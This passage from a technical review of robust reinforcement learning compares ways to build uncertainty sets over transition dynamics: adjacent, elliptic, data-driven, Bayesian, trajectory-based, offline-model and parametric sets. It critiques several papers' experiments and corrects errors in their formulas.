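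The adjacent set allows transitions to any state reachable under at least one action. This matters in a grid world where every move succeeds, because each action there has a single possible next state. A set restricted to the support of the chosen action would contain only the nominal model, the same problem that KL balls have with deterministic simulators. The adjacent set pools the actions, so an agent trying to walk along a cliff edge can go over it, because the action "down" leads there. If any state can follow any other, every state is a neighbour and the adjacent set is identical to the unrestricted one.

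A drawback of pooling is that the penalty is the same for every action in a state. If one command can wreck a machine in a single step, the adversary may cause the wreck after any command, even the most cautious. The robust policy learns to avoid states from which a bad state can be reached in one step, but the penalty doesn't help it choose the action that makes the bad state less likely.

For small problems, Hwang and Hong propose ARQ-Learning (adjacent robust Q-learning). The learner records every transition it sees, adds the next state to its list of neighbours for the current state, and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

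$$r+\gamma(1-R)V(s')+\gamma R\min_{x\in\hat{\mathcal{N}}_s}V(x),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{N}}_s$ is the list so far. They prove that the number of samples needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the least visited state-action pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the learner's path takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Robust Q-learning with the smaller set has a bound of the same order as ordinary Q-learning. However, the proof assumes that the list for each state already includes its worst neighbour. Hwang and Hong expect normal training to ensure this with high probability, but an agent visits an edge less often as it learns to avoid it, so whether the list includes the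 worst neighbour depends heavily on early exploration.

### The pessimistic agent

Storing a list of neighbours takes a lot of memory when there are many states, and is impossible when states are continuous. Hwang and Hong replace the list with a second learner, the pessimistic agent, which receives the negative of the robust agent's reward and so learns to minimise that reward.

At each training step, the simulator places both agents in the same state $s$. The robust agent takes its action and reaches $s'$, while the pessimistic agent takes an action of its own and reaches $x'$. The robust agent then learns from both outcomes, using the target

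$$r+\gamma(1-R)V(s')+\gamma R\,V(x').$$

The nominal simulator produced $x'$, so $x'$ must be a neighbour of $s$, and the method needs no search over states. Starting both agents from the same state helps the agent that seeks disaster, which tends to end its episodes early and would visit little of the state space on its own. This requires a simulator that can return to a chosen state, which rules out training directly on most real machines.

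The pessimistic agent finds the worst neighbour only approximately, because it looks for the state from which a hostile policy could do the most harm, which need not be the worst state for a competent policy. Chance in the transitions causes a larger gap, because the pessimistic agent can pick the worst action but not the worst outcome of an action. Suppose flying on is the drone's only action. The pessimistic agent must then fly on too, so $x'$ follows the nominal distribution, and the target averages 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 9.8 instead of 9.62 and no longer provides any protection. This gap does not arise in a deterministic simulator, where each action has only one outcome.

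### What the experiments found

Hwang and Hong trained each method five times per task and tested each trained agent 100 times in an altered environment. In some tests they replaced the agent's action with a random one with some probability, and in others they changed the simulator's parameters.

In the cliff-walking grid, ordinary Q-learning took the shortest path, directly above the cliff. ARQ-Learning and its version with a pessimistic agent took a wider path and withstood the random actions. Robust Q-learning with the ordinary contamination set did not learn to stay away from the cliff, which is what the reduction to a smaller discount factor would predict.

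For larger tasks, Hwang and Hong added the pessimistic agent to two standard deep-learning methods: DQN, for a finite choice of actions, and DDPG, for continuous ones such as motor torques. PR-DQN and PR-DDPG got higher rewards than the ordinary methods in some of the perturbed tests, though the ordinary methods sometimes did better when nothing had changed. The sizes of these gains are hard to state exactly because the paper shows rewards only as curves. On three simulated walking and running robots (Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah), PR-DDPG took 7.5 to 7.9 hours to train, compared with 3.2 to 4.7 hours for DDPG.

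The random-action tests favour the adjacent set because, in a deterministic simulator, moving to a neighbouring state is the same as taking another action. The set therefore describes almost exactly the disturbance that these tests apply. The tests with changed parameters are a more independent check. The comparison with ordinary contamination is also weaker in the large tasks than in the grid, because no deep-learning version of ordinary contamination existed and Hwang and Hong had to build one. Their version took the worst value from a buffer of stored network estimates, and the worst of many noisy estimates is likely to be too extreme. Its poor results may come partly from this shortcut and not from the contamination set.

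When Hwang and Hong replaced the pessimistic agent with an untrained one that picked a neighbour at random, PR-DDPG did about as well. They take this as a sign that the adjacent set tolerates poor choices of $x'$, since even those are plausible. Training on random neighbours rather than worst cases resembles domain randomisation, and the result suggests that using plausible disturbances may account for more of the benefit than searching for the worst ones.

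Hwang and Hong (2025, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*) base their set on the premise that a transition impossible in the simulator will probably stay impossible in the field. The ordinary set remains in use, even where the adjacent one would seem suitable. In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) speed up robust Q-learning by taking the starting values from a language model that reads a description of a maze. Their agent moves through mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares, yet the adversary may send it to the worst square anywhere. For the largest mazes they set $\gamma=0.7$ and $R=0.5$, so the effective discount factor is 0.35. After ten steps, the goal's reward of 5 is discounted to about 0.0001, compared with 0.14 under $\gamma$ alone. They study the speed of convergence rather than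 realism, and the ordinary set's simple update has obvious advantages for that purpose.

### Sets with a direction

A limit on the next state doesn't limit the direction of an error. The adjacent set still lets the lighter drone sink more often, because "low" is a neighbouring state. Ma and Huang address this fault in trading, where the direction of the error is well known. They train agents on past prices, which the agents' own orders cannot affect. In a live market, a large order uses up the best offers and moves the price, an effect called market impact. In a snapshot of Amazon's order book from June 2012, a buyer of 100 shares would have paid \$223.95 each, and a buyer of 1,000 shares an average of \$224.21.

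Their buy-order example has five possible prices, which can be read as ordered from highest to lowest. The perturbation $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon,-2\varepsilon,0,0)$ moves probability from the middle price to the two higher ones, as a buy order might, while $(0,0,-2\varepsilon,\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ moves it to the two lower ones. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius $2\varepsilon$ contains both perturbations, and any other radius would either include both or exclude both.

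An elliptic set can. Ma and Huang choose $N$ reference perturbations $u_1,\dots,u_N$, called foci, for each state-action pair and keep every perturbation whose distances to the foci add up to at most $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{s,a}=\left\{u : \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert u-u_n\rVert\le\beta,\;\; \sum_{s'}u(s')=0\right\}.$$

The perturbed distribution is $\bar p_{s,a}+u$. With one focus at zero, the set is the usual ball. With two foci and the $L_2$ norm, it is an ordinary ellipse. A designer who expects a buy order to raise the price can put one focus at zero, to represent no impact, and the other at the expected upward shift.

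### Solving for the worst case

With two foci, the $L_2$ norm and $\beta>\lVert u_2-u_1\rVert_2$, the worst perturbation has an explicit formula. Let $v$ be the vector of next-state values, $d=u_2-u_1$ and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones. Then

$$u^*=\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}-\frac{\sqrt{\beta^2-\lVert d\rVert_2^2}}{2}\cdot\frac{\Omega^{-1}w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Omega^{-1}w}},\qquad \Omega=I-\frac{dd^\top}{\beta^2},\qquad w=v+\mu\mathbf{1},$$

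where $\mu=-\,v^\top\Omega^{-1}\mathbf{1}\,/\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Omega^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. The calculation starts at the midpoint between the foci and moves against the values, taking probability from good states and giving it to bad ones. The constant $\mu$ keeps the total probability at one, and the matrix $\Omega^{-1}$ stretches the move along the line that joins the foci. A learner can add $\gamma v^\top u^*$ to its ordinary update and needs no separate optimisation.

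The lighter drone shows the effect. If we leave out "crash" for now, the values of "low", "level" and "high" are (8, 10, 10) and their nominal probabilities are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). One focus is at zero and the other, 0.141 away, is at $(0,-0.1,0.1)$, which makes the drone rise twice as often. With $\beta=0.15$, the worst case in the ellipse raises the probability of "low" only to 0.12, and the value is 9.76. The smallest $L_2$ ball around the nominal distribution that contains the second focus raises that probability to 0.22, for a value of 9.57. If aborting were worth 9.7, the robust policy would abort under the ball and fly on under the ellipse.

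The ellipse still contains some errors in the wrong direction, because it extends a little beyond each focus. It also doesn't exclude unreachable states. When "crash" is put back in the calculation, its worst-case probability is 0.021 with the same foci and $\beta$. Ma and Huang acknowledge that their sets need not be absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal model and suggest combining them with divergences. Restricting transitions to neighbouring states would also help, but the explicit formula would no longer apply as it stands.

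Two of the explicit solutions in the version that Ma and Huang posted in October 2025 need correction. Case (a) covers a single focus and any $L_p$ norm. It gives

$$u^*=u_1+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(w)\odot|w|^{q-1}}{\lVert w\rVert_q^{q-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $w$ is again the value vector plus a constant. With the plus sign, the second term raises the expected value by $\beta\lVert w\rVert_q$, which is the best case in the set. For the drone and the $L_2$ ball above, the supposed worst case would be worth 10.03, more than the best next state. The sign should be a minus, as it is in the two-focus solutions and in the lemma on which the argument draws, although the proof of case (a) repeats the plus. The ordinary ball is an instance of this case, so a program that copied the printed formula would train its ball-based agent for the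 best outcome.

Case (b), for two foci and the $L_1$ norm, has a less visible error. Its formula starts at the midpoint of the foci and moves $(\beta-\lVert d\rVert_1)/2$ of probability from the best state to the worst. Suppose three states are worth 0, 1 and 2, the foci are zero and $(0.1,-0.1,0)$, and $\beta=0.22$. The formula gives $(0.06,-0.05,-0.01)$, which lowers the expected value by 0.07. The second focus is also in the set and lowers the expected value by 0.1, so the formula can miss the worst case. Ma and Huang used this version in their trading test.

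### The trading test

Ma and Huang trained agents on minute-by-minute data from May 2021 to May 2022, without market impact. They then tested them on data from 9 June to 9 December 2022 with simulated impact, filling each order from a reconstructed order book at the average price of the shares it used up. The assets were Meta shares (META), Microsoft shares (MSFT) and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index (SPY). For comparison, they included a momentum strategy, which involves no learning and bets that recent price moves will continue.

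The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the return on an investment relative to how much that return fluctuates.

| Asset | Ellipse | Ball | Non-robust | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META | 2.48 | −0.28 | 1.74 | −0.95 |
| MSFT | 1.20 | −0.82 | −1.75 | 1.10 |
| SPY | 1.60 | 0.17 | −1.64 | 1.69 |

Training with the ellipse beat both training with the ball and non-robust training on all three assets. On SPY, momentum trading had a higher Sharpe ratio than the ellipse, although Ma and Huang claim in the caption to their results that the ellipse always had the highest. Momentum also had the smallest maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) on every asset. On META, the ball did worse than non-robust training on both return and drawdown, which fits the criticism that it protects against the wrong things.

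Three assets over one half-year provide only limited evidence, though. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1.4 here. With an error that large, the ellipse's lead of 0.10 over momentum on MSFT is no evidence that it performs better, and its lead of 0.74 over non-robust training on META is only weak evidence. The assets are also not independent tests, because the index SPY tracks includes both companies. The results table gives one figure for each method and asset, with no measure of how much results vary across repeated training runs.

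The small radius used in the experiments also casts doubt on the results. Ma and Huang let the adversary perturb only the price at which an order is filled, with three possible levels, so even their ball was limited to nearby prices. They report $\beta=0.0001$ for both robust methods, after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 on the training period. An $L_1$ ball of that radius lets the adversary move at most 0.00005 of probability among the three prices. So small a set seems unlikely to have lowered the Sharpe ratio on META by 2.02 and raised it on SPY by 1.81. Random differences between training runs are a more likely cause, and they could affect the ellipse's results just as much.

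The ellipse's formula requires the foci to be closer together than $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.0001$ they almost coincide. If both lie at the expected price shift, the set is in effect one corrected model, and the agent trains on a better nominal model with hardly any worst case around it. The set would then exclude the original nominal model, which is the right one for an order too small to move the price.

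Ma and Huang chose the direction of the foci by hand rather than estimating it from order-book records. The shift is 0.1 towards the higher price for a purchase and towards the lower price for a sale. The focus they print for a purchase, $(0.1-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, sums to −0.9, but perturbations must sum to zero. Every valid perturbation is therefore at least 0.9 away from it, so the set would be empty with $\beta=0.0001$. They print no second focus, so their description is not enough to reconstruct the set they tested.

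In a second experiment, an agent moved money among five funds while Ma and Huang increased the sums to around \$200 million. They measured how much market impact changed the final portfolio value, as a share of the initial cash. This difference grew sharply for the non-robust agent and stayed small for the elliptic one. The comparison didn't include an agent using a ball, so it supports allowing for market impact but not the choice of an ellipse to do it. Ma and Huang also caution that simulated impact may be inaccurate at extreme volumes, because a very large order can set off trades by other institutions.

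Ma and Huang claim only that an ellipse makes over-conservatism less likely, and even that depends on where the foci are. An ellipse with one focus at zero lies inside a ball of radius $\beta$ around the nominal model, but an ellipse with both foci elsewhere may contain harmful dynamics that the ball excludes.

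## How can data decide which dynamics are plausible?

Ma and Huang set the direction and size of their perturbations by hand. Designers can instead set the size from recorded transitions, and in some methods the shape as well. Suppose the drone's designers have a log of 100 steps from the same state and action. The drone ended low 10 times, level 80 times and high 10 times, and it never crashed. These shares match the nominal probabilities used above, but the designers can't tell from the log alone whether a crash is impossible or only rare.

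### From a sample count to a radius

A concentration inequality limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. Weissman and colleagues published one for the $L_1$ distance in 2003. If $\hat p$ holds the observed shares from $n$ samples and there are $S$ possible next states, then, in a slightly simplified form,

$$\Pr\left(\lVert \hat p-p\rVert_1\ge\epsilon\right)\le 2^{S}e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

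Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted error rate $\delta$ gives the radius:

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

With four next states, 100 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is about 0.34. The adversary may then move 0.17 of probability to "crash", which never occurred in the log. This lowers the value of flying on from 9.8 to 8.1, so the robust policy aborts, which is worth 9.2. The radius shrinks only with the square root of the sample count, so it takes about 800 samples to bring it below 0.12, where flying on becomes the better choice.

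The inequality assumes only independent samples from one fixed distribution and a known number of next states. It therefore has to hold for the least favourable distribution, which makes the radius large.

A guarantee for a whole MDP needs every state-action pair's set to contain the true distribution at the same time. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) describes the standard solution, which is to divide $\delta$ among all the pairs. This replaces $2^S/\delta$ in the formula with $SA\,2^S/\delta$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With 100 states, five actions and 100 samples per pair, the radius is 1.25. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so the adversary can move more than 60 per cent of the probability. To keep the radius constant as the number of states grows, the samples per pair must grow in proportion to $S$, and the whole data set roughly in proportion to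 $S^2$.

More data can't correct a wrong model. Suppose half of the logged steps came from flights with a fresh battery, where the drone sinks 5 per cent of the time, and half from flights with a worn one, where it sinks 25 per cent of the time. If the state doesn't record the battery, the estimate settles at 15 per cent. The true dynamics for each battery are 0.2 away from this estimate in $L_1$ distance, so the ball includes both at 100 samples but excludes both at 10,000, when its radius is 0.034.

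### What a Bayesian posterior adds

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible dynamics, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. For transition probabilities, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which needs one positive number per next state. A uniform prior sets all four numbers to 1, and updating it only requires adding the counts. The drone's posterior therefore has the numbers (1, 11, 81, 11). Under it, the probability of a crash is below

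$$1-0.05^{1/103}\approx 0.029$$

with 95 per cent certainty.

This is about a sixth of the 0.17 above, but most of the difference arises because it bounds only the crash probability. A frequentist can also bound that probability alone, and the upper bound is 0.030, because at that crash probability a log of 100 steps would contain no crash only about 5 per cent of the time. Weissman's inequality covers errors in all four probabilities at once, and the ball then lets the adversary apply the whole allowed error to the worst of them.

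The frequentist guarantee also treats the dynamics as fixed and the data as random, while the Bayesian one does the reverse. Under the frequentist guarantee, if many teams each collected 100 samples, at least 95 per cent of their sets would contain the true distribution. The Bayesian guarantee gives the probability that the crash rate is below 0.029 for this particular log, under the chosen prior. If the prior's four numbers were 0.1 instead of 1, the same log would give a bound of about 0.006. When data are sparse, the prior largely determines what the set contains. The prior can also include physical knowledge, because if it rules out a crash, the posterior does too.

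To turn the posterior into an uncertainty set, Russel and Petrik take the smallest $L_1$ ball around the posterior mean that leaves out less than $\delta/(SA)$ of the posterior probability. They find its radius by drawing samples from the posterior and sorting them by distance from the mean. For the drone, a normal approximation gives a radius of roughly 0.17, half of Weissman's. The adversary can still raise the crash probability to about 0.095, more than three times the posterior's upper bound, which makes flying on worth about 8.8. The policy aborts again because the data determine only the ball's size, not its shape.

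### The percentile criterion

Designers often want a policy whose return will exceed some promised level with high confidence. The percentile criterion expresses this directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max\left\{y:\Pr\left(R(\pi,P)\ge y\mid\text{data}\right)\ge 1-\delta\right\}$$

The inner quantity is also called the value at risk. The probability is over which dynamics are true, while $R(\pi,P)$ already averages over randomness within an episode. Finding the best policy under this criterion is computationally hard in general, so Russel and Petrik use a robust MDP to maximise a lower bound on the value at risk.

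A set that contains the true dynamics with probability 95 per cent gives such a bound, but they show that this condition is stronger than necessary. In the drone's case, under the posterior above, flying on has an expected value of at least about 9.5 with probability 95 per cent. A set whose only member is a distribution under which flying on is worth 9.5 therefore gives a valid 95 per cent guarantee, even though the posterior probability that this member is exactly the truth is zero. Any larger set that includes this member has an equal or lower minimum, so its guarantee is valid too. Flying on beats aborting under the single-member set, whereas the credible ball guaranteed only 8.8 for flying on at the same confidence.

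This works only if the values of the next states are known, and in a sequential problem they depend on the policy and on the set. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), therefore builds the two together. For each candidate value function $v$ and each state-action pair, it defines the distributions that are pessimistic enough:

$$\mathcal{K}_{s,a}(v)=\left\{p\in\Delta(\mathcal{S}):\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')\le y_{s,a}(v)\right\},$$

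where $y_{s,a}(v)$ is the level that the true expectation exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The algorithm finds the smallest $L_1$ ball that touches $\mathcal{K}_{s,a}(v)$ for every candidate so far, solves the robust MDP with those balls, and adds the resulting value function to the candidates. It stops once the balls are safe for the value function they produce. Since this may never happen, the implementation switches to the ordinary credible balls after 100 rounds.

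The method has no frequentist version because it relies on the data being fixed. Fixed data determine the robust value function, so the set needs to be safe only for that function. A frequentist guarantee treats the data as random, which makes the value function random too.

Russel and Petrik measured the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return possible under the true dynamics. On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, they used an uninformative prior. The credible balls were only slightly better than the frequentist ones, while RSVF narrowed the gap considerably. On a model of a growing animal population, with an informative prior, the credible balls had a larger advantage over the frequentist ones, and RSVF again did better than both. The guaranteed return never exceeded the policy's actual return for any robust method, although the confidence levels allowed this in 5 or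 10 per cent of cases, so even the RSVF sets were larger than necessary.

The experiments measured the size of the guarantee, not whether a tighter set leads to a policy with a higher return. In the earlier one-step tests, the true dynamics came from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, which favours those methods. The frequentist baseline was also modified to treat every unseen transition as impossible, so it can exclude the true dynamics, as a KL ball around an estimate can.

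### Weighted balls

A simpler way to use the values is to keep the ball and stretch it. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give each next state a weight $w_i$ and use the set

$$\left\{p\in\Delta(\mathcal{S}):\sum_i w_i\,|p_i-\bar p_i|\le\psi\right\}.$$

They take a rough estimate of the value function and let $b_i$ be the distance of state $i$'s value from a central value. Their lower bound on the robust value is highest when the weight $w_i$ is proportional to $b_i$, or to $b_i^{1/3}$ for an $L_\infty$ ball. Moving probability to a disastrous state then uses up more of the radius. They recompute the radius for the new shape, so the ball keeps its confidence level while becoming thinner in harmful directions and wider in harmless ones.

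They compared guaranteed returns on an inventory problem and on cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. At 95 per cent confidence the results were:

| Ball | Radius from | Inventory, unweighted | Inventory, weighted | Cart-pole, unweighted | Cart-pole, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Posterior | 291 | 414 | 40.48 | 47.29 |
| $L_1$ | Hoeffding bound | 180 | 238 | 9.14 | 45.09 |
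| $L_\infty$ | Posterior | 153 | 258 | 38.94 | 47.44 |
| $L_\infty$ | Hoeffding bound | 117 | 242 | 36.94 | 47.31 |

Weighting raised every guarantee. Lowering the confidence level helped far less. At 50 per cent confidence, the guarantee from the unweighted $L_1$ Hoeffding ball on the inventory problem was 192 instead of 180. A designer who finds a robust policy too cautious may therefore gain more by changing the shape of the set than by lowering the confidence level.

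The weights depend on how harmful a state is, not on whether the system can reach it, so moving probability to an impossible crash uses more of the adversary's budget but is still allowed. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) also calls credible regions impractical when there are many states and actions, because the regions must cover all state-action pairs at once. With 1,000 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, each ball must contain 99.995 per cent of its posterior, and the 1,000 posterior samples per pair that Russel and Petrik drew would be too few to estimate its radius. According to *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), credible regions can be sub-optimal for the percentile criterion even with optimised weights.

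### Updating the set while the agent learns

All these sets are built from data collected beforehand. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) object that Russel and Petrik's procedure requires too much computation for large problems and assumes that a single fixed model produced the data. Their agent keeps a Dirichlet posterior for each state-action pair, adds each new transition to the counts, and recentres an $L_1$ ball on the posterior mean.

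The radius of the uncertainty set stays fixed, because optimising it again after every update would take too much computation. The set therefore moves with the data but doesn't shrink. A radius that suits 100 observations is too small for ten and needlessly large for 10,000, so the set's confidence level changes with the amount of data.

The agent handles the remaining uncertainty through exploration. Derman and colleagues derive a recursive upper bound on the posterior variance of the robust action values, in which each state-action pair contributes an amount inversely proportional to its number of visits. When choosing an action, the agent adds random noise scaled to this bound to each robust value, which leads it to try actions it knows little about. In their experiments, a neural-network version called DQN-URBE adapted to changed dynamics much faster than robust methods with fixed uncertainty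 sets.

The counts adapt slowly because they include all earlier episodes. After 1,000 observations of the old dynamics, 100 observations of the new ones make up only 9 per cent of the total, so the centre of the ball hardly moves. A Dirichlet posterior assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it is the wrong model for a system that changes.

### Sets fitted to whole trajectories

When a log covers only part of the state space, separate sets for each pair leave most pairs with no evidence at all. Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, share evidence between states by constraining features of whole trajectories. A feature $\phi(s,a,s')$ might record that a robot failed to move in the intended direction. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that collected the data and $\hat\kappa$ the average feature total per logged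 trajectory. The set is

$$\left\{P:\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi,P}\left[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]-\hat\kappa\,\right\rVert\le\beta\right\}.$$

The set contains the dynamics under which the old policy would have produced roughly the recorded totals. It isn't rectangular, because a high failure rate in one place has to be offset by a lower rate elsewhere.

The same form of constraint can express physical limits. For example, a feature can count jumps between squares that are not neighbours. Its recorded total is zero, so with $\beta=0$ the adversary can't add such a jump anywhere the old policy would go. The constraint has no effect where that policy never went. If a short log happens to contain no falls, an exact match on a feature that counts them also rules out falls.

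The adversary in this problem must lower the new policy's return while keeping the old policy's features at their target values, and its best choice depends on the history. Tirinzoni and colleagues add one number to the state, which tracks how likely the actions so far are under the new policy relative to the old one. They can then use dynamic programming again, over a grid of values for that number.

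They tested the method on square grids of increasing size, with 50 trajectories from a random policy each time. Every method was close to optimal on grids up to about seven squares a side, but only theirs stayed close to optimal on larger ones. In a second test, the agent had to control an invasive species at the lowest cost. With 50 trajectories from a policy that intervened 10 per cent of the time, their method's average cost was 99.4, compared with 111.9 for a rectangular set. With 100 trajectories from a policy that intervened 20 per cent of the time, the costs were nearly equal, at 103.7 and 103.8. Sharing evidence therefore seems to help most when there is little of it. Sharing also relies on features that a designer chooses by hand, and a feature that groups dry floor with ice would wrongly apply the failure rate of one to the other.

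### A confidence band around a learned model

Counts are of no use when states are continuous, because the system almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A learned model can predict the next state instead and attach a margin of error to each prediction. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, consider dynamics of the form $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\bar a_t)+\omega_t$, where $\bar a_t$ is the action of an outside party, such as another driver during a lane merge, and $\omega_t$ is noise. After each episode, they keep every model inside a band:

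$$\mathcal{M}=\left\{\tilde f:\;|\tilde f-\mu|\le\beta\,\sigma\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's prediction, $\sigma$ its uncertainty due to limited data, and $\beta$ a scaling factor. The inequality applies to each coordinate separately. Unlike the balls discussed earlier, this set gives position and velocity margins in their own units, and it can include shifted dynamics even if the nominal model has no randomness.

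Each model in the band can be written as $\mu+\beta\eta\sigma$, with each coordinate of $\eta$ between −1 and 1, so choosing a model means choosing $\eta$ at each step. Ganguly and colleagues choose the agent's policy under the most favourable models, which sends the agent to places where the band is still wide, and the outside party's policy under the least favourable ones. The agent is robust to the outside party's actions but optimistic where it is unsure of the dynamics. This suits learning by trial better than final deployment.

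They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best robust policy and its average violation of a safety constraint both tend to zero. The bound on the total shortfall includes a factor of the form $(\beta C)^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ depends on how steeply the dynamics can change. If $\beta C$ is 2 and $H$ is 50, this factor is about $10^{15}$, so the bound gives little information about how soon the agent becomes reliable.

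The proof also assumes that the band is calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true $f$ lies inside it for all states, actions and episodes at once. Where data are sparse, a calibrated band is wide and the worst case is severe. A model of the wrong class can instead give a band that is too narrow. For example, a model that assumes smooth motion may give a narrow band around a walking robot's next velocity just before the foot strikes the floor, and then no model in the set predicts the impact. Ganguly and colleagues note that neural networks' error estimates can be recalibrated for predictions one step ahead. However, recalibration also needs data, so it can't check the band where there are none.

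### The worst model that fits an offline log

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a fixed log and can't collect more data. A policy trained inside a model of that log tends to seek out places where the model is mistakenly optimistic. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train the policy against the worst model that still fits the log. They take the set from a theoretical paper by Uehara and Sun (2021):

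$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{D}}=\left\{\hat T:\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\right]\le\xi\right\},$$

where $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ is the model that makes the logged transitions most likely and TV is the total variation distance.

The limit applies to an average over the log. If some state-action pairs make up a thousandth of the log, a $\xi$ of 0.001 lets the adversary choose any dynamics for them, and pairs missing from the log have no limit. For a drone whose log includes no descents, the set contains a model in which every descent from cruising height ends in a crash within one step. Including such models keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, as intended, but it treats unobserved transitions as plausible.

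RAMBO approximates the set with a penalty. After fitting an ensemble of neural networks to the log, it alternates between improving the policy on short simulated runs and updating the model to reduce

$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\hat T}-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\right].$$

The first term makes bad outcomes more likely under the current policy, and the second keeps the model close to the log. On twelve logs from simulated walking and running robots, RAMBO scored a normalised total of 826, compared with 773 for the best earlier method and 694 for RAMBO without the adversarial term. Rigter and colleagues chose among three settings for each log, one of which had $\lambda=0$, by testing them in the real environment. When they chose with a rule that used only the log, the total was 786. On six maze-navigation logs, RAMBO scored 67, compared with 378 for the best method without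 a model.

The set's guarantee assumes that the model class includes the true dynamics. Each network in RAMBO predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states. If a foot either grips or slips, for example, a single Gaussian centres on an outcome in between that may never happen, and adversarial training starts with that error in the model.

The training may also have been only weakly adversarial, since $\lambda$ was just 0.0003 where it was not zero. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varied $\lambda$ and found that, on one log, values up to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated returns. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates fell towards very large negative numbers. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports unstable learning in RAMBO.

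Qiao and colleagues' method, ROMI, replaces the penalty with a radius. For each logged next state $s'$, it samples states within a distance $\xi$, finds the lowest value among them, and trains the model to predict next states with about that value. A second network reweights the logged transitions so that the model still learns by fitting real data. As the radius increased from 0.01 to 10, value estimates fell steadily but did not collapse. Across the same twelve tasks, ROMI scored 954, compared with 928 for the next best method and 804 for RAMBO in their comparison.

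They derive this state ball from a Wasserstein set, but the equality they claim doesn't hold for the distance they define, which limits how far probability moves on average. It holds if the limit applies to the furthest that any probability moves. With the drone's four states one unit apart and a radius of 0.1, no outcome is within 0.1 of another, so the state ball leaves the value at 9.8, while the Wasserstein ball gave 9.0. The state ball is more realistic in that it prevents long jumps, but it is still a norm ball, and at a large radius it includes positions that the robot's joints can't take.

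The benchmark tests for RAMBO and ROMI ran each policy in the same simulated environment that had produced its log, so high scores show robustness to errors in the learned model, but not to changes after logging, such as a heavier payload or a worn motor. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that leading offline methods lack robustness to such changes because their policies overfit the log or the model. Its algorithm, ROMBRL, treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the worst model responds. Unlike RAMBO's alternating updates, each ROMBRL policy update accounts for how the worst model will change in response. But if the payload never varied in the log, ROMBRL's set is built without evidence of how a different payload would change the dynamics.

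## How can physical parameters, and limits on how fast they change, define the set?

A simulator can calculate the effect of a heavier payload even if the payload never varied in the log, because the payload's mass is a parameter in the simulator's equations of motion. A designer can therefore build an uncertainty set by varying a few such parameters and including every resulting model.

### One set of equations, many pendulums

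Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, illustrate such sets with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. If a mass $m$ hangs from a light rod of length $\ell$, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque $u$, the angular velocity $\dot\theta$ changes over a step of $\Delta$ seconds according to

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=\dot\theta_t+\Delta\left(\frac{u_t}{m\ell^2}-\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta_t\right),$$

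where $\theta$ is the angle from the lowest point and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Let $\psi=(m,\ell)$ be the parameter vector, $\Psi$ the values it may take, and $p_\psi$ the resulting dynamics. The parametric set is then $\{p_\psi:\psi\in\Psi\}$.

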